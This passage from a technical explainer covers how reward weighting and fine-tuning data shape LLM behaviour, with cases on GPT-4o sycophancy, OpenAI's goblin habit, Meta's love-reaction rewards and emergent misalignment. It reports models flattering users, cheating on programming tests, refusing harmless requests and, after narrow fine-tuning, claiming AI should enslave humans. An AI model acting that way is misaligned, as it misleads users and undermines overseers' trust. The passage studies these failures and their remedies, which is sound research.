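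Invented numbers can show how the explanation would work. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan, and the model can write an honest reply or a flattering one. The primary reward gives the honest reply 1.0 and the flattering one 0.6. User ratings give them 0.5 and 0.8. Training maximises

total = primary reward + w × user rating

| Weight on ratings, w | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
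| 0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 1.33 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

The flattering reply scores 0.4 lower than the honest one on the primary reward and 0.3w higher on the weighted ratings, so it has the higher total once w exceeds 0.4 ÷ 0.3, or about 1.33. The honest reply's advantage on the primary reward is unchanged, but the ratings now outweigh it.

With a KL penalty, the shift is gradual. As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy multiplies each reply's starting probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results. If the two replies start out equally likely and β is 0.2, the flattering reply has a probability of 12% at w = 0, 38% at w = 1 and 73% at w = 2. Flattery is therefore three times as common at w = 1 as at w = 0, even though w is still below the threshold.

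Changes that pass when tested separately can fail when combined. In the same example, the honest reply leads by 0.1 at w = 1. Suppose that another change to training favours the flattering reply by 0.2. With that change alone, the honest reply would still lead by 0.2, but with the ratings added as well, the flattering reply would lead by 0.1.

The weights can be a misleading guide to each signal's influence on the total if one signal varies more than another. Suppose the primary reward has a weight of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 across a group of responses, while the ratings have a weight of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the two are uncorrelated, the ratings produce 86% of the variance in the total, despite having half the weight. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn music into programs, gives this as a reason not to add rewards together before GRPO normalises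 them.

### A similar experiment with published weights

Meta ran an experiment much like OpenAI's update and published the weights it gave each reward signal. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would mark a response with a heart, which Meta calls a "love reaction". They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. They weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 in all three, and varied the weight on love reactions. In an A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

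| Weight on love reactions | Change in love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.3 roughly tripled the gain in love reactions and quadrupled the loss in helpfulness. Safety scores also fell, by similar amounts in both versions. The paper says training maintained helpfulness and safety, which is hard to reconcile with a 16% drop.

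Users tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye in every turn, for instance when a user typed gibberish. Both new versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

The reward model had passed a demanding test before this training. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of love reactions. It also correctly predicted that real users would give the new versions love reactions more often. A more accurate reward model would not have solved the problem, because love reactions are a poor measure of usefulness. The test on the ten earlier versions could not have shown this, because Meta had not trained those versions directly for love reactions.

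Unlike in the business-plan example, each reward had its own set of prompts, so no single response received the weighted sum. The objectives competed because they all changed the same model. Even so, the experiment shows that a fairly small weight on user approval can change a large model's behaviour, and that trying several weights can reveal the harm. Han and colleagues could see the harm because they scored helpfulness separately.

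### What fixed weights cannot reach

Suppose the model in the business-plan example could also write a tactful reply that explains the plan's flaws warmly. If this reply earns a primary reward of 0.85 and a rating of 0.68, it has the highest total for any w between 0.83 and 2.08, so a developer can get this reply by choosing a weight in that range.

But suppose the tactful reply earns only 0.78 and 0.63. Users still like it better than the honest reply, and the primary reward still ranks it above the flattering one, yet no weight gives it the highest total. At w = 1.33, where the other two replies tie at 1.67, it scores 1.62. On a graph with one reward on each axis, it lies below the line between the other two. The Pareto front bends inwards there, which makes the front non-convex, and a weighted sum can't select a point on an inward bend.

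A minimum rating can select the tactful reply, which has the highest primary reward among replies rated at least 0.6. But the minimum must apply to every reply. If it applies only to the average rating, the model can meet it by flattering the user a third of the time and being blunt otherwise. This gives an average rating of 0.6 and an average primary reward of 0.87, higher than the tactful reply's 0.78.

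Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, point out that classical theory usually assumes a convex problem, but the set of policies a language model can represent is not convex. Inward bends are therefore possible in real fine-tuning, though this doesn't show how common they are.

### Stopping before a reward misleads

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) tried replacing fixed weights with targets. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the wording matched a human reply. The other measured whether the line had the same intent as the human reply, such as asking a question or giving information. In place of human judgement, they used an average of several other automatic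 measures of text quality and diversity.

The researchers first looked for each reward's "proxy point", beyond which a higher reward means worse text. They trained models on one reward at a time, without a KL penalty, and repeatedly measured text quality. Quality rose with each reward, then fell. They then fitted a surface of quality against both rewards and used the two reward values at its highest point as targets. These targets differed from the two separate peaks because the rewards were correlated, and training towards the joint targets worked better than training towards the separate peaks.

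The second stage keeps the model as close as possible to the original GPT-2 while requiring each reward to reach its target:

minimise KL(model, original) subject to rewardᵢ = θᵢ for every i

Here θᵢ is the target for reward i. Each reward has a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, that changes during training. The weight rises while the reward is below its target and falls while the reward is above it. The weight can become negative, and training then pushes the reward back down, which never happens with a fixed positive weight.

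This method produced better text than ordinary training with fixed weights, even though the researchers had chosen those weights from ten trial runs, the same number they used to find the proxy points. It also remained more stable when they trained three times as long. Quality levelled off early when the targets were 10% too low, while targets 10% too high led the model to over-optimise both rewards, which reduced quality. Another version searched for the targets within a single run, which used much less computation.

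The results come from one small model with two rewards, and no human judged the text. All versions of the method also need some access to the true goal, as Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge. In the business-plan example, a developer could set a limit on user ratings only after noticing that higher ratings had started to mean more flattery.

### Why some objectives get worse

Adaptive weights don't always solve the problem. Lu and Jiang compared seven ways of combining objectives on three small models: Qwen2.5-1.5B, its instruction-tuned version and Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They trained each model to solve mathematics problems from the Math500 dataset. The objectives were accuracy, conciseness and clarity, and simple rules scored each response 0 or 1 on each.

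Each of the seven methods failed to improve at least one objective on at least some models. Lu and Jiang call this cross-objective interference. The table shows the main results with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm.

| Method | How it combines the objectives | Reported problem |
|---|---|---|
| Linear weighting | Fixed, equal weights | Quickly lost accuracy on one Qwen2.5 model |
| Dynamic weighting | Weights that change during training | Quickly lost accuracy on the same model |
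| GradNorm | Weights that balance the sizes of the gradients | Quickly lost accuracy on the other Qwen2.5 model |
| Lagrangian | Accuracy, with targets for the other two | Kept accuracy but neglected the other two |
| PAMA | A version of MGDA for language models | Kept accuracy but neglected the other two |
| Tchebycheff | Improves whichever objective is furthest from its best value | Collapsed |
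| MGDA | Looks for a direction that improves every objective | Interference on some models |

MGDA combines gradients instead of rewards. Suppose training tries to raise two objectives whose gradients are (4, 1) and (−1, 1). A step along their sum, (3, 2), lowers the second objective, because −1 × 3 + 1 × 2 = −1. MGDA steps along the shortest weighted average of the two gradients, (0, 1), which raises both objectives equally. Other methods remove the conflicting part of each gradient.

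Lu and Jiang explain interference with a simple rule. Let s be the combined score and r the reward for one objective. A small training step of size η multiplies each response's probability by roughly 1 + η(s − average s). The average of r therefore changes by

η × average of r(s − average s) = η × covariance(r, s)

Training on a combined score s raises an individual reward r if responses with high s also tend to have high r, and lowers it if they tend to have low r. When s is a weighted sum of rewards, the covariance of r with s is the weighted sum of r's covariances with all the rewards, including r itself.

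In an invented example, 10% of responses are correct, half are concise, half are clear, and none of the correct ones is concise or clear. Accuracy has a variance of 0.09, and its covariance with each of the other rewards is −0.05. With equal weights, the three terms add up to −0.01, so accuracy falls while the combined score rises. Doubling the weight on accuracy gives 0.18 − 0.10 = 0.08, so accuracy improves. Rare successes have little variance, so a hard objective can get worse while easier ones improve, even with equal weights. Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, has a similar intuition about GPT-4o, which is that reinforcement learning will always optimise the objective that is easiest to move.

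The rule holds for small steps, but the evidence that it explains these failures is incomplete. Lu and Jiang plot covariances only for Qwen3-1.7B-Base trained with their own remedy, and ordinary methods could also improve all three objectives for this model. They also found that the gradients of the three objectives rarely conflicted, and conclude that interference has a deeper cause. But if no two gradients conflict, a small enough step along any positively weighted sum of them can't make an objective worse. The declines must therefore come from occasional conflicts, noisy gradient estimates, larger steps or differences between the training and test problems.

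Their remedy, Covariance Targeted Weight Adaptation (CTWA), tracks the covariance between each reward and how strongly training reinforces each response. If a covariance stays below its target, the method raises that objective's weight. A shortfall of 0.1 raises the weight by about 0.5% per step, or 65% over 100 steps. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, CTWA had the highest accuracy and competitive results on conciseness and clarity. On the Qwen2.5 models, the Lagrangian method was sometimes slightly more accurate, but CTWA did better on the other two objectives.

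The comparison somewhat favours CTWA because its targets, 0.15 for accuracy and 0.08 for each of the others, gave accuracy extra protection, while linear weighting started with equal weights. CTWA's weights also never fall, and with GRPO a target can become unreachable. GRPO's advantages have a standard deviation of 1, so the covariance can't exceed the standard deviation of the reward. If a model gets 98% of its attempts right on every problem, that limit is 0.14, below the target of 0.15. The weight on accuracy would then keep rising even though accuracy could barely improve.

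A second theorem is meant to explain why some models are affected more than others. It suggests that training can stall if the model rarely produces the best response, if that response scores only slightly higher than the others, or if the gradients from different tokens cancel out. But even under the most favourable assumptions, its guarantee for a 1,024-token response, the longest these models could write, applies only if the model produces the single best response word for word at least 6% of the time. Few models would do this on a hard problem.

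### Normalising each reward separately

GRPO has a further difficulty with several rewards, because it normalises only their total. Suppose a group has two responses, and each can earn one point for correctness and one for format. By the formula given earlier, GRPO assigns advantages of −1 and 1 whether the totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, so a response that meets both goals gets no more credit than one that meets a single goal.

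Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, normalise each reward within the group first and then add up the results:

A = w₁(r₁ − mean r₁)/(standard deviation of r₁) + w₂(r₂ − mean r₂)/(standard deviation of r₂) + …

The advantages in the example are now −1 and 1 for totals of 0 and 1, but −2 and 2 for totals of 0 and 2. A final normalisation over the whole batch stops the advantages from growing as developers add rewards. Each reward now has the same spread within a group before weighting, so in the earlier example with weights of 1 and 0.5, the primary reward's share of the variance would rise from 14% to 80%.

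Liu and colleagues tested this on models learning to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. Averaged over five runs, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct reached 32.8% accuracy with GDPO, compared with 30.2% with GRPO, and formatted 80.7% of its responses correctly, compared with 76.3%. Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, reduced correct formatting to 0%.

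They also trained three models on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. The models trained with GDPO were more accurate than those trained with GRPO in 10 of 15 comparisons, less accurate in four and equally accurate in one. The GDPO models exceeded the length limit less often in all 15. But on the 2024 AIME, the hardest test, all three models were less accurate after training with either method than before.

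Training raised the easy length reward almost to its maximum within about 100 steps, while accuracy dropped. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly affected how often DeepSeek-R1-7B exceeded the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect.

The researchers got better results with a different reward, which gave credit for a short response only if the answer was also correct. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-R1-7B on the AIME.

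| Training | Accuracy | Responses over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length counts only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length counts only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only the last version improved on the original model's accuracy. The test has just 30 questions, so the 2-point gain may be luck. The conditional reward also made the effect of changing the weights more predictable. With it, lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of long responses.

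Separate normalisation wouldn't necessarily protect against flattery. In a group with only the honest and the flattering reply, the honest one gets 1 for the primary reward and −1 for the rating, and the flattering one gets the reverse. Flattery then wins whenever w exceeds 1, whereas with the original rewards w had to exceed 1.33. GDPO makes the two signals equally strong, even though the primary reward differed more between the replies. It can also magnify trivial differences. A gap between primary rewards of 0.81 and 0.80 would count as much as one between 1.0 and 0.6.

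### Could better weights have prevented the failure?

A low enough weight on user ratings would presumably have kept the new reward from making GPT-4o more sycophantic. But OpenAI had no test to show how low the weight needed to be, and its A/B tests favored the update. In the business-plan example, raising w past 1.33 increases the average rating from 0.5 to 0.8, so a developer who chose the weight by user approval would choose one that produces flattery.

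More sophisticated weighting methods have the same weakness. CTWA and GDPO can balance only the rewards that developers give them. The constrained method of Moskovitz and colleagues needs an independent measure to find where ratings become misleading. A developer could add any of these methods to GPT-4o's training and still not know whether the model had become more sycophantic.

OpenAI believed that the primary reward had been restraining sycophancy. The company could have counted a thumbs-up only for replies with a primary reward above some minimum. In the business-plan example, a minimum of 0.8 would have prevented the flattering reply from benefiting from its ratings, whatever their weight. Han and colleagues similarly suggest counting love reactions only if the helpfulness score is high. Both versions work only if the other score is low for the bad reply. OpenAI could also have required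 the average primary reward not to fall, but small gains on most prompts could have hidden much worse advice on a few.

Better weighting could therefore have lowered the risk, but OpenAI would still have needed a test for sycophancy. Such a test was feasible. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic, a rival company, had developed one in 2022. Even without such a test, OpenAI could have delayed the launch when its testers raised concerns, and it later called going ahead a mistake.

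The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI scored responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as part of the reward in training GPT-5. On an offline test where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and the reasoning version 0.040. In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses from the main model were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users than with GPT-4o.

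These are large improvements, but GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so they don't isolate the effect of the new reward. If the tests used the same definition of sycophancy as the training, they would also miss whatever that definition leaves out. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users complained GPT-5 was colder. They also report that an internal memo from October 2025 set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

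## A reward for one personality that spread: OpenAI's goblins

In late 2025, ChatGPT began to mention goblins more often. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the root cause was a reward for "Nerdy", one of several personalities that users could choose. Unlike the user-ratings reward in the GPT-4o update, this reward applied only under the Nerdy system prompt, but the goblins also appeared without that prompt.

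OpenAI first looked into the habit in November, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked for those words to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" 52%, which didn't seem alarming at the time. GPT-5.4 brought an even bigger rise, and this time OpenAI broke the figures down by personality. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, a rate per response about 78 times that of all other ChatGPT responses.

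No test score or training metric had shown a problem. One goblin in an answer can be charming, and a reward that scores each response separately can't measure how often a user has already seen the same joke. If the reward favoured goblins, the average reward would have gone up as goblins became more common.

### Auditing the reward

Part of the concentration came from the Nerdy system prompt, which asked for playful language. To find out whether training also contributed, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses that the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning. Codex checked whether those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" scored higher than those without. The Nerdy reward stood out because it gave higher scores to responses with the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets.

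OpenAI doesn't report the size of the advantage or the number of datasets, but there must be at least 21, because no smaller number gives a percentage that rounds to 76.2%. If the reward had no tendency to favour the words and the datasets were independent, it would favour them in 16 or more of 21 datasets only about 1% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

It is less clear that the reward favoured the words themselves. Creature words may have been more common in the most playful responses, which the reward was meant to favour. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes a similar case. Four reward models showed no preference for a particular word when tested on it directly, but they gave a model's responses higher average scores when they contained the word, because those responses were better in other ways. OpenAI could distinguish between these explanations by replacing "goblin"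 with another word in the same response and scoring it again.

Either kind of reward can teach the habit. For example, GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so a word that often appears in good responses gains probability along with whatever made them good. Hidden preferences are also common in reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models and found biases related to length, sycophancy and overconfidence, and a bias towards the styles of particular models.

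### How the habit left the personality

A reward can affect behaviour outside the condition where it applies because the model uses the same parameters everywhere. Suppose that training the Nerdy personality raises the logit of "goblin" by 1 in every context. As long as the word remains rare, its probability is multiplied by about 2.7, whether it started at 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. OpenAI found a similar pattern during training, when mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it.

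The habit could also spread through training data. Developers often fine-tune models on responses that earlier models wrote, and those responses may carry a habit into training for ordinary conversations. OpenAI describes the result as a feedback loop with five steps, and the evidence is stronger for some steps than for others.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Training rewards a playful style | Known, since OpenAI designed the reward to do this |
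| 2. Some rewarded responses contain a creature word | Measured in the audit of the reward |
| 3. The model uses the word more often during training | Measured with and without the Nerdy prompt |
| 4. OpenAI uses the model's responses for supervised fine-tuning | Partly measured: GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained many examples with the words, but OpenAI does not trace them to Nerdy training |
| 5. The fine-tuned model uses the word more readily | Inferred, with no reported comparison of training with and without those examples |

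OpenAI also inferred that the reward caused the rise in step 3. Repeating the training without the Nerdy reward would test this directly, but OpenAI reports no such run.

### Do shared parameters always spread a habit?

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this by fine-tuning small open models on answers that mentioned goblins. When they trained a model under the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit was mostly limited to that prompt. The model mentioned goblins 62 percentage points more often under it than under other prompts.

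The result changed if the model had already learned to mention goblins without a system prompt. The table gives the share of answers that mention a goblin, averaged over three training prompts.

| Goblin training | Under the training prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Without a system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Under the training prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Without a system prompt, then under the training prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

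Training under a specific prompt had almost no effect elsewhere on its own, but it raised the rate elsewhere by about 22 points when it followed the earlier training. This suggests that the two routes can reinforce each other. If reused outputs teach a model to mention goblins in ordinary conversation, later training on the Nerdy personality could make the model mention them more often everywhere.

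Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour under every prompt, and that the effects of training spread further when training changes this persona. In line with this, habits tended to spread more when the model's internal representation of the training prompt was closer to that of its default prompt. However, the goblin experiments used supervised fine-tuning, while OpenAI applied its reward through reinforcement learning. In a separate reinforcement learning experiment, a model that learned to cheat on programming tests under one prompt cheated about as often under three others, including one that forbade cheating.

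### Does reusing outputs amplify a habit?

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) studied the last step of OpenAI's loop. They gave models traits such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism, then repeatedly trained new models on the previous model's outputs. With supervised fine-tuning, the traits usually persisted or faded. In the few cases where a trait grew stronger, the effect usually disappeared in repeat runs with different random seeds.

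With DPO, by contrast, traits reliably grew stronger when each round continued from the previous model and treated that model's responses as better than the original model's. The growth mostly stopped when each round restarted from the original model.

These experiments used small datasets, so their results may not hold at OpenAI's scale. But they suggest that copying alone tends to preserve a habit, and that a habit usually grows only if something favours it. A reward could favour a habit by influencing which outputs developers reuse. Suppose 1% of responses mention a goblin and developers keep the highest-scoring quarter of all responses for fine-tuning. If they keep 30% of the goblin responses, the goblin share rises to 1.2%. If each new model copies this share exactly and the process repeats, the share reaches about 6% after ten rounds. Without the preference for goblins, it stays at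 1%. OpenAI doesn't say how it selected the responses it reused.

### Removing the goblins

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions from GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered out training data containing creature words. The search had also turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, which a filter for only "goblin" and "gremlin" would have missed. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

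These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, although it launched without the Nerdy personality. Copying from the fine-tuning data could explain why the habit persisted, but probably not why it grew. The Nerdy reward may still have been part of GPT-5.5's training, but OpenAI neither confirms this nor rules it out.

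Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that when OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki asked for a unicorn drawn in text characters, he got something more like a goblin. As a stopgap, OpenAI told the model in Codex never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Willison (2026) published the instruction the day before OpenAI's report. Such an instruction does not change the model's parameters, so the model can start mentioning goblins again wherever the instruction is missing.

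OpenAI could also have penalised creature words in the reward, but this might have replaced one bad habit with another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with GRPO and a penalty on long responses. The responses became shorter, but the model also became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Neither problem appeared without the penalty.

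Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score on a fixed set of test responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the problem elsewhere. To tell the two apart, developers need to train or select responses with the corrected reward and measure several possible biases in the results. None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed came with enough evidence to show that it had worked. OpenAI removed the reward instead of patching it, which avoids the risk of a patch moving the problem elsewhere.

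Zhao and colleagues tested a remedy that requires no list of forbidden words. It is a targeted loss, a KL penalty that applies only to the model's behaviour under its default prompt:

L = task loss under the training prompt + KL(original model, trained model) under the default prompt

They trained Qwen3-4B to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", a habit that normally spreads widely to other prompts. The penalty cut the goblin rate under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose from 56.0% to 61.0%. In the programming experiment, a similar penalty nearly eliminated the cheating and kept most of the improvement in accuracy, whereas an ordinary KL penalty lost much of it.

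This could have limited the spread of goblins before anyone noticed them. But the penalty preserves whatever the original model does, so it wouldn't remove a habit the model had already learned in an earlier round of fine-tuning.

### Datasets that teach unintended cues

A similar problem can arise without a faulty reward. Developers assemble fine-tuning data from many datasets, each meant to teach a particular behaviour, and a model may learn to associate that behaviour with some incidental feature of the prompts. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) call this process "chunky post-training" in *Chunky Post-Training*. In their simplest example, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked "Is 5+8=13?" and replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13.

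To find such failures, they built a search tool called SURF. A user first describes a type of failure, such as contradicting someone who is right. The search then works as follows:

1. SURF picks up to five prompt features at random, such as "mentions a programming concept", from a list based on real training prompts.
2. A language model writes a prompt with those features, and the model under test answers it.
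3. A judge scores the answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it fails.
4. SURF keeps the worst failures and gives each feature a weight equal to the total score of the saved failures in which it appears. Features with more weight are more likely to appear in the next round.

Each round typically tries 360 prompts, and the researchers ran about 15 searches in parallel. The table shows how many of the 75 final prompts for each model and behaviour produced a failure.

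| Failure | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4.1 mini | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a harmless request | 100% | 100% | 1% | 100% | 13% | 100% | 97% |
| Ignoring distress or other needs | 12% | 91% | 39% | 63% | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Wrongly contradicting the user | 52% | 39% | 9% | 23% | 12% | 13% | 85% |
| Needless code | 28% | 15% | 32% | 0% | 12% | 4% | 47% |
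| Needless maths | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 8% | 24% | 13% |

SURF searches for prompts that cause failures, so these figures don't show how often users encounter them. The failures usually survived small changes in wording, but some depended on surprising details. Haiku denied that 2+5=7 in all 20 attempts when asked "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never when asked "Is it true that 2+5=7?"

### Tracing a failure to its data

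A second tool, TURF, searches for the cause of an unwanted behaviour. It finds the 1,000 training responses that most resemble the behaviour and counts the features their prompts share. Murray and colleagues applied it to Tülu 3, an open model whose training data is public. Tülu 3 sometimes wrote code when a prompt used formal language. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in its training data, and 85% of those uses came from one programming dataset.

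Another dataset taught Tülu 3 to push back on false claims. About 250 of its examples corrected questions such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" The model also learned to deny that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Murray and colleagues trained new models with fewer of these examples, or with added questions about real inventions. Both changes reduced the false denials, and the models still rejected over 90% of the false claims. These experiments are much stronger evidence of a cause than the similarities that TURF finds.

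Unintended cues can also distort benchmark scores. When the researchers rewrote reasoning questions in a format from Tülu 3's data-extraction training exercises, the model's answers became 70% shorter and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B's results barely changed. A benchmark with only the original format would not have revealed the problem.

Murray and colleagues recommend checking both the combined dataset and its parts, and searching for failures before release. Removing misleading examples, adding balancing ones, or using a detailed system prompt can help. Larger versions of Tülu 3 also learned the same kinds of cues. Later preference training and reinforcement learning strengthened some cues and weakened others, but generally didn't eliminate them.

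### Which faults each method can find

OpenAI found the goblins because people noticed them, then located the source by splitting an average, first by personality and then by reward. Counting words works when a fault shows up as a particular word. It would not have found Haiku's arithmetic problem, because those answers use ordinary words.

SURF can find a fault before anyone complains, but someone must first describe the type of failure to look for. It also evaluates each answer separately, so it would probably have missed the goblins, which were a problem mainly because they appeared so often. TURF might have helped OpenAI find the creature words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, but not the reward that had favoured them.

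Reading the data is an unreliable substitute. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built thousands of ordinary-looking datasets that change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. On a sample of 64, machine-learning researchers predicted a side effect correctly in 63% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A frontier language model was correct in 86%. The datasets came from a search for surprising effects, so ordinary data may be easier to judge. But a developer who screens real data must also think of which side effects to look for. Ye and colleagues cite a dataset of business skills that made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest, an effect discovered after the model's release.

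## Adding a safety term to narrow fine-tuning

The best-known side effect of fine-tuning data is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad answers makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the answer didn't mention. On new programming tasks, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. But it also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of ordinary questions unrelated to programming, such as recommending illegal acts or claiming that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never gave misaligned answers to these questions, while the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 did so about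 50% of the time.

A developer may want to train a model on a narrow dataset without changing its behaviour elsewhere. The obvious way to do this is to add a second term to the loss, computed on examples of good behaviour.

### What the task loss leaves open

Suppose a task dataset, T, contains only bad medical advice. One model might learn to give bad advice only about medicine, which is the narrow solution. Another might learn to give bad advice about everything, which is the general solution. If both models assign the same probabilities to the answers in T, their losses are identical. The loss doesn't measure how a model answers questions about other topics, such as money, so reweighting the examples in T can't distinguish the two solutions.

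Which solution a model learns therefore depends on which one gradient descent reaches more easily. Soligo, Turner and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, compared them directly. To get a narrow model at all, they had to penalise changes in the model's behaviour in other domains. They then found three advantages of the general solution:

- It reached a lower training loss for a given size of parameter change.
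- Small disturbances to what the model had learned raised its training loss less.
- A change of a given size had more effect on the model's predictions of pretraining text, which suggests that the general solution uses a distinction the model had already learned.

A model that misbehaves everywhere (the general model) fits bad medical advice better than one that misbehaves only on medical questions (the narrow model). One possible reason is that the narrow model must first identify which questions are medical, and cross-entropy penalises its mistakes heavily. Suppose both models give the next token of a bad answer a probability of 0.9, but the narrow model fails to recognise 2% of the medical questions and gives the token a probability of 0.01 on those. Its mean loss is 0.195, compared with 0.105 for the general model.

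Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that their measures lack a strong theoretical basis and that they did not test whether the measures predict how a model will generalise. The comparison is also a little unfair to the narrow model, because an extra training penalty is likely to raise its task loss.

A different optimization path might reach a narrow solution without a safety term. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for one by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, including some that repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. They searched for pairs of runs in which one was better aligned than the other despite a lower training loss. The largest alignment gap among these pairs shrank as they added test questions, as it would if the gaps were mostly noise. In most of their other experiments,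 misalignment rose as training loss fell, so stopping early would help mainly by teaching the model less of the task. The search covered only one model and one dataset, and it doesn't rule out better solutions that changing the schedule can't reach.

How far the misalignment generalizes is also a matter of degree. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how far 822 test prompts lay from the training prompts in the original model's internal representations. Prompts that were further away drew less harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure somewhat overstates how well distance predicts harmful answers, because it was calculated from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and used the layer of each model that gave the best result. But the data's format clearly matters,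 since presenting the same content as code instead of as advice reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

### Five safety terms

In 2025, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, in *Selective Generalization*, compared ways to use a small set of safety examples, A, during training on T. The main ones are as follows, where CE is the mean cross-entropy:

- Mixing: L = CE(T and A together)
- Up-weighting: L = CE(T) + λ CE(A)
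- KL penalty: L = CE(T) + β × average over A of KL(trained model, original model)
- Matching representations: L = CE(T) + β × average over A and over layers of |h − h₀|²
- Gradient projection: replace the task gradient g_T with g_T − (g_T·g_A / |g_A|²) g_A

In the fourth formula, h is the list of numbers that represents the text at one layer of the trained model, and h₀ is the corresponding list in the original model. In the fifth, g_A is the gradient of the loss on A.

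With 6,000 task examples and 300 safety examples, plain mixing gives the safety examples about 5% of the weight, and up-weighting lets a developer choose a larger share. Both methods teach the model to imitate the answers in the safety examples. The KL penalty and representation matching instead compare the trained model with the original on those examples and penalise any difference.

Gradient projection removes the part of each task step that would affect the loss on A. Suppose g_T is (3, −4) and g_A is (0, 2). Training steps against the gradient, so the plain task step is (−3, 4), which raises the loss on A because 2 × 4 = 8 is positive. Projection changes the gradient to (3, 0), and the step no longer affects the loss on A, to a first approximation. Projection also slows learning, since the gradient's length falls from 5 to 3. If g_T were (3, 4), projection would still reduce it to (3,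 0), even though the original step would have lowered the loss on A.

The comparison included three other methods. One added the DPO loss on pairs of good and bad answers. The other two, Safe LoRA and O-LoRA, restrict the directions in which fine-tuning can change the parameters, and neither did well.

### Bad medical advice

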